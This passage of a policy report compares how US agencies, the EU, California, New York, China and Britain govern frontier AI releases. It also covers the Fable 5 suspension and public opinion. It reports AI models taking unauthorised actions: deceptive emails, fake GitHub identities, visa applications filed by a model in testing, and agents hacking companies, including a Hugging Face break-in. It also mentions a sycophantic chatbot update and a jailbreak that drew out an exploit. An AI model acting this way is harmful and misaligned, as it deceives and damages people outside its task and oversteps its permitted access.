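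In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave a House committee a fuller official explanation (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Other departments had not reviewed the decision because, he said, letters of this kind did not require it. He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

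*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account, traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government sent the directive after learning of the report.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. When it repeated the exercise, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also objected to the standard behind the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak,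 so recalling models for that reason would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to call the problem small because one of its popular products was off the market. But outsiders with the Amazon report could check its claim about other models. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the fix. In the reported testimony, Kessler gave no technical evidence to the contrary.

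A cautious official might reply that nobody could know within three days whether a small bypass would lead to a larger one that exposed the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. That uncertainty would justify a short pause, but it is a weaker reason for banning foreigners, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell American customers from foreign ones.

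Members of Congress had similar questions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of twelve (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked, among other things, who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem first.

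#### Is using a chatbot an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, described the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. His letter covered all foreign nationals, although the rule he cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia.

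*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises a more basic doubt that using Fable 5 may not count as an export at all. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

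The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. According to the essay, distillation is a weak basis for the order because BIS has said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the challenge.

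#### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

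The other terms covered much more than the bypass. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff support and computing power for their research.

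The suspension also harmed security, because defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks, and many of those abroad lost it for longer. Some European lawmakers began calling Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

### GPT-5.6 and the government's customer list

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. On 26 June it released the models, including the flagship Sol, only to a small group of customers. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. It said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

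The concerns came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. Nobody published criteria for getting on the list.

OpenAI's own rules did not require this. Sol was below the company's Critical threshold for hacking because it had found flaws in two browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI defended a phased release as a sensible precaution, but Altman wrote on the day that the company had been planning an open launch.

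The request may have come with a phone call in which Lutnick told Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. Techopedia repeats a report of the call, but the evidence for it is thin. Even without a call, Altman had reason to take the request seriously, because two weeks earlier Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the wide release followed on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. Both accounts can be accurate, since OpenAI did not legally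 need permission but waited thirteen days for something that worked much like it.

### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but it would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later the companies were still working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

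Outsiders rely on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), these people say a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. One source said the government's approach amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

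During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees get only limited access. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release.

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the public release. But by then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, so a review this late does little to prevent harm during internal use and testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

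#### Why open-weight models are outside

The framework does not cover open-weight models, and officials reportedly wrote into it that nothing in it restricts such models after release. The practical reason is that the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with Washington. "China doesn't care about that," one source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba make some of the strongest open-weight models and have no reason to send them to the NSA.

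This reasonably explains leaving out Chinese models, but not open-weight models from American companies, which could volunteer like any others. A review before release would arguably matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Export controls probably wouldn't help after release either, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

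Smaller developers are unsure whether the exclusion helps or hurts them. They avoid the delay, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

### The dispute over British testing

In 2025, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST (2025) credited this work with improving security at both companies. In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked the two companies not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them.

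A senior official gave Politico two reasons for wanting a US review before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got them, and the developers were American companies. Anthropic appears to have agreed. It released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and did not give it to AISI.

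The security reason makes some sense, even with a close ally, when a model can find unknown flaws in software that American agencies use. But AISI often gets a model about a week before launch, and if US agencies use up that week, the British results arrive too late to affect the release. Those results can be useful. In July, AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as deceptive emails and fake identities on the software site GitHub.

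The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No written rule had set the policy, so the administration could change it without issuing one.

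### Mandatory reporting and the new task force

The administration was stricter about accidents. In early October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and fix them. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

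Axios had pointed out a month earlier that Congress has never defined what counts as an incident or who should investigate one, although some states have passed their own laws. It is therefore hard to say what federal rule a company would break by not disclosing an incident.

The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. CISA helped lead the design of the June framework but had no visible place on the new body, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. On 12 November, after the midterm elections, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The law under which much of this information is already shared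 was due to expire in December.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

Critics with different politics think so. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI but now opposes its recent decisions, sees an informal regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, expects something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

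The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the longest version of the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that companies now go along with requests because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

Kessler came close to confirming this. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he answered that companies now know BIS, his bureau, can restrict the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in the June order. BIS was asking for $301 million for enforcement at the time, up from $122 million.

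No federal law requires developers to submit their models, and companies with open or less advanced models can ignore the framework. A Semafor columnist thinks critics are reading too much into the secrecy, because the government has little to hide when it has barely worked out how to evaluate these models. He also thinks some secrecy is justified, since early access helps the government prepare its defences and its own hacking operations.

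That is a good argument for keeping the hacking benchmark and the test results secret, but not the procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object, because none of this would help an attacker.

The arrangement is only formally voluntary for the few American companies at the frontier, and it gives them less protection than a licence would. A drug company knows it may sell an approved medicine, and it can go to court if the regulator withdraws approval without good reason. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before launching Fable 5, including on attempts to break its safeguards, and still lost the model three days after release. The June order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

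The evidence for this is two interventions in one month, before the framework was finished. No developer is known to have refused a request since, so it is unclear whether the government would carry out Kessler's threat.

An unpublished process also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which led some people to suspect that the export controls were a punishment. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against that, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But it reasonably worries that, in the future, officials who help choose the trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a model before an election and leave out the other. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier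 models, wants a civilian agency to do the job in public.

### The harms the review leaves out

The review is mainly about hacking. The benchmark in the June order measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and hacking was the main worry about both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. CAISI's separate agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The August framework refers to "national security risks", which officials might read to include those weapons and perhaps models that escape their developers' control.

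The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to security against attacks. The order doesn't require officials to consider a model's effect on its users, or bias, privacy, political manipulation or lost jobs. Even if OpenAI had given the NSA the sycophantic GPT-4o update for the full 30 days, a test of its hacking ability would have found nothing wrong.

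## What do laws in force require before a model is released?

The European Union, California and China have binding rules for general-purpose models. These rules are public, unlike the White House framework of August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Britain has no such law and relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

The main difference between these laws is who decides how much risk is acceptable. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own criteria. China's government sets the criteria, including the share of test answers that may break the rules. The EU names some of the risks that a developer must consider but lets the developer decide how much of each to accept.

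| Regime | Which models? | Which harms? | What must happen before release? | Can an authority stop it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | "Systemic" risks, including four that developers must always consider | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce the risks | Yes, but the developer needs no prior approval | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
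| California | Above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
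| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | 31 listed risks, many of them political | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| UK | None | None | Nothing | Not under any law on frontier AI | None |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations that computers perform to train a model. The European threshold of 10^25 is ten trillion trillion, and the American one is ten times higher.

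### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties apply to open-weight models too.

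The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This notice may be due months before launch, but the developer does not have to wait for permission to release the model.

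The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer goes through roughly these steps:

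1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. It tests the model, normally with help from outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. These must include measurable levels of ability and allow a safety margin, and the developer has to justify them.
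4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to give its reasons to an authority that can challenge them. The timing weakens this check, because the model report isn't due until the model goes on the market. In some cases, the developer can send an interim version then and complete it up to 15 business days later. Unless the developer has discussed the model with the AI Office earlier, officials may first see the full argument on launch day.

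It is also unclear whether the code would have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which doesn't quite fit a chatbot that flatters its users unintentionally. OpenAI might have had to treat the update as a risk to public health, but the company itself would have decided whether it was one.

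#### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards, and make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

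The known uses of the Commission's powers have been mild so far. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

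In October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

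The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs people who can read a long model report, repeat some of the tests and argue with a company's specialists, and the companies want to hire the same people.

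### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and which safeguards they trigger. Under the act, a harm is catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

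By the day it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. The report does not need state approval. After release, the developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

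SB 53 also makes the company's framework enforceable. Suppose a developer promises two weeks of outside testing for its most capable models, then launches one after five days. Before 2026, it would have risked bad publicity. Now the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. But if the developer had never promised outside testing, the same launch would be legal. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

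The fines are small for companies of this size. The $1 million maximum for one violation equals what 5,000 subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan pay in one month. A lawsuit could still harm a company in other ways, such as by exposing internal documents and worrying investors.

Supporters see these light requirements as a way for lawmakers to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better laws later. This approach makes sense only if officials do check the evidence, and the report says California still needs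 to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

New York nearly adopted a legal criterion for release, though a vague one. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, banned developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

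The amended RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will collect their filings and can write further rules. Illinois has a similar law, according to Ziosi.

### Why counting computation misses capable models

Legislators based the threshold on training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is a single number, and it used to be a fairly good guide to a model's ability. Capability tests are more relevant, but they happen later, and their results depend on how the tester runs them.

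Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably fewer, even counting the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

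SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore appear to fall outside the definition, and SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a risk report when it released them.

Anthropic itself probably remains covered. A developer with enough revenue still needs a published framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and one commenter in the same discussion thought that Mythos and Fable may well have exceeded it. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so the public has not necessarily missed anything. But SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from publishing less next year about models below the threshold.

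The incident rules also apply only to frontier models, so they have the same gap. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

McCandlish also said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed. Developers keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so people who assumed SB 53 covered a particular Claude model could not check.

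Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a call for rules that would mainly burden others.

A lower computation threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an invented rate. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028. By then it would be well below even the European threshold but just as dangerous. The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California the legislature would have to change the definition, although a state agency must review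 it every year from 2027.

Other single measures have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan likes the measure for research, but points out that it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve scientific problems. A law would be more robust if it applied to any model that met at least one of several triggers, such as computation, test results or number of users.

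### China's pass marks

China mainly regulates the service that people use. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. That covers nearly any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system and had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The measures do not cover research or internal use, and they do not seem to cover a company that publishes a model's weights without offering a service.

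The assessment follows a technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is political and covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government, support for separatism and damage to the country's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. The other four are discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

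The 2024 standard set numerical pass marks:

- The company samples at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, including questions about Chinese politics, history and culture.

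The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot decline every political question. The company must also check its training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content.

Of the regimes compared here, China's gives officials the most control before release, because a service cannot legally open to the public without registration. Officials can also suspend a registered service that later breaks the rules. But the 31 risks do not include help with hacking or making a biological weapon, the harms most likely to hold up a release in California or Europe.

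China's example suggests that government criteria aren't always safer than a company's own. Officials can require companies to address the wrong harms, or put harms to the government ahead of harms to the public. Companies can also train a model to do well on the test without making it much safer in other ways. Still, a company under such a system can't make the test easier by lowering its own standards, as a developer in California can.

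Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators could write that rule fairly easily because hardly anyone thinks such material has a legitimate use, but hacking ability is harder to ban because defenders need it too.

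### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Authorities can also act under laws that have little to do with AI. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, had not properly informed people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

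The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

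The Garante got several changes to ChatGPT within a month, faster than the AI Act's procedures will probably work, although a court later overturned its fine. But it could act only on data protection. If ChatGPT had helped people make weapons while handling personal data lawfully, the Garante would have had no grounds for an order.

The block also worked because OpenAI ran the service itself. When the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025, it could restrict the company's own chatbot, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

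An Italian block on OpenAI is less likely today because the company has since set up its European base in Ireland. Under EU rules, the Irish authority now leads its data protection cases.

### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most experienced testers of frontier models in any government, but it gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It said Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal power to obtain models for testing, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee wanted the government to decide what risk is acceptable and to be accountable to Parliament for those decisions.

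On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before their commercial release. She compared AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

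The following day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models. His main worry was that Britain might pass such a law and then lose access to the models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and British organisations need their models partly to defend themselves against attackers who use similar ones. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The government hopes instead to agree on common safeguards with other countries during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

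According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain the delays there. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the two figures, it would account for about four releases in every hundred. But the EU is a much larger market, and developers that accept its rules might not accept similar ones in Britain.

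Voluntary access has not been secure either. In September, the White House briefly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, even though Britain had passed no law that could have provoked the request.

On 19 October the government proposed new legal powers in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding AI security incidents and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Under either description, officials could investigate particular companies over cyber risks, but a developer would not have to pass a test before each release.

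## How much say does the public have?

None of the companies or governments described so far gives the public a vote on whether to release a model. People can still influence releases indirectly by answering opinion polls, voting in elections, commenting on draft rules, taking part when companies ask for public input, complaining publicly, or no longer using a product.

### What people tell pollsters

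Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% of adults held this view, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, which polls for the Associated Press, found similar results in October, with 64% saying too fast and 8% too slowly. The parties differ little. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

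Americans have also become more worried. The share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The share who feel more excited halved, from 18% to 9%. In November the research site Our World in Data compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

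Opinion varies between countries. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, an average of 51% said that products using AI excited them and 50% said such products made them nervous. Often the same people felt both. In Britain the figures were 29% and 62%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which groups the country with the United States and other anxious English-speaking nations. Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, so no single country's opinion can represent the people affected.

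It is hard to get from any of these answers to a view about releases. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might want a halt to new models, stricter tests, or just fewer chatbots in schools. The questions that come closest are in a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June as the first Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for it, in November and December 2025. Asked what would ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, people could pick three answers from a list:

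- making AI companies legally liable for harm (47%)
- putting safety before growth (44%)
- independent watchdogs with real power (29%)
- slowing development for safety (27%)

A watchdog with real power could presumably stop a release. But people were choosing among general aims, so their answers don't show whether they would want every model to pass a test first, or who should set the pass mark. They were clearer that AI companies should not decide alone. Only 15% trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 43% trusted independent experts.

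The survey also shows that the public's main worries differ from the harms that can hold up a release. Job loss came first, at 64%, but OpenAI's frameworks set no threshold for it. The fear that people will stop thinking for themselves came second, at 56%. However, people worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue", and much of the companies' testing checks whether models could help criminals and terrorists.

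### Should polls guide release decisions?

One reason for doubt is that many people know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" about it, and 19% said hardly anything. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some AI questions, and that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". Pollsters who have to avoid such terms can't usefully ask whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for harmful hacking requests was high enough.

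Answers also depend on how a question is worded, especially when it mentions a drawback. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Pollsters usually ask about the pace of AI without mentioning any drawback of slowing down. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and some of them might answer the question about pace differently if told that slowing down meant waiting longer for a treatment.

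Two polls from late 2025 seem to contradict each other about who should be in charge of AI. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee it, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last. The results probably differ because Fox split government into three options, which together got 61%, while Anthropic asked how much people trusted each institution.

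A third objection is that people keep using what they say they fear. About a quarter of American adults now use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, as NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows. But there is nothing odd about driving to work every day and wanting the government to crash-test cars. (Whether using a product means consenting to its release is a separate question.)

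The heaviest users' answers help test both the knowledge objection and this one. About 6% of the people in Anthropic's survey used AI daily both at work and at home. They worried less than others and were less keen to slow AI down, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents. Because these enthusiasts chose to use AI a lot, the comparison can't prove that familiarity leaves opinions unchanged, but it does make the demand for oversight harder to dismiss as ignorance.

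Different pollsters, using different questions, keep finding that majorities in both parties want more caution and more outside control, so polls are decent evidence of the general direction the public favors. They are poor evidence of what people want done about any particular model, and there is no institution that people trust to act on them. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

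### Elections and consultations

An election has already changed the rules on releases. After Trump won, he scrapped Biden's requirement to share safety test results. Elections are usually a weak way to decide such specific issues, though, and very few people can have voted for him with that rule in mind.

AI was more prominent in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties talked about lost jobs, children using chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. None of these issues concerns which models should be released to the public. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI probably swung few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also concluded that groups campaigning for AI safety had done better than those the industry backed, and that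 strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

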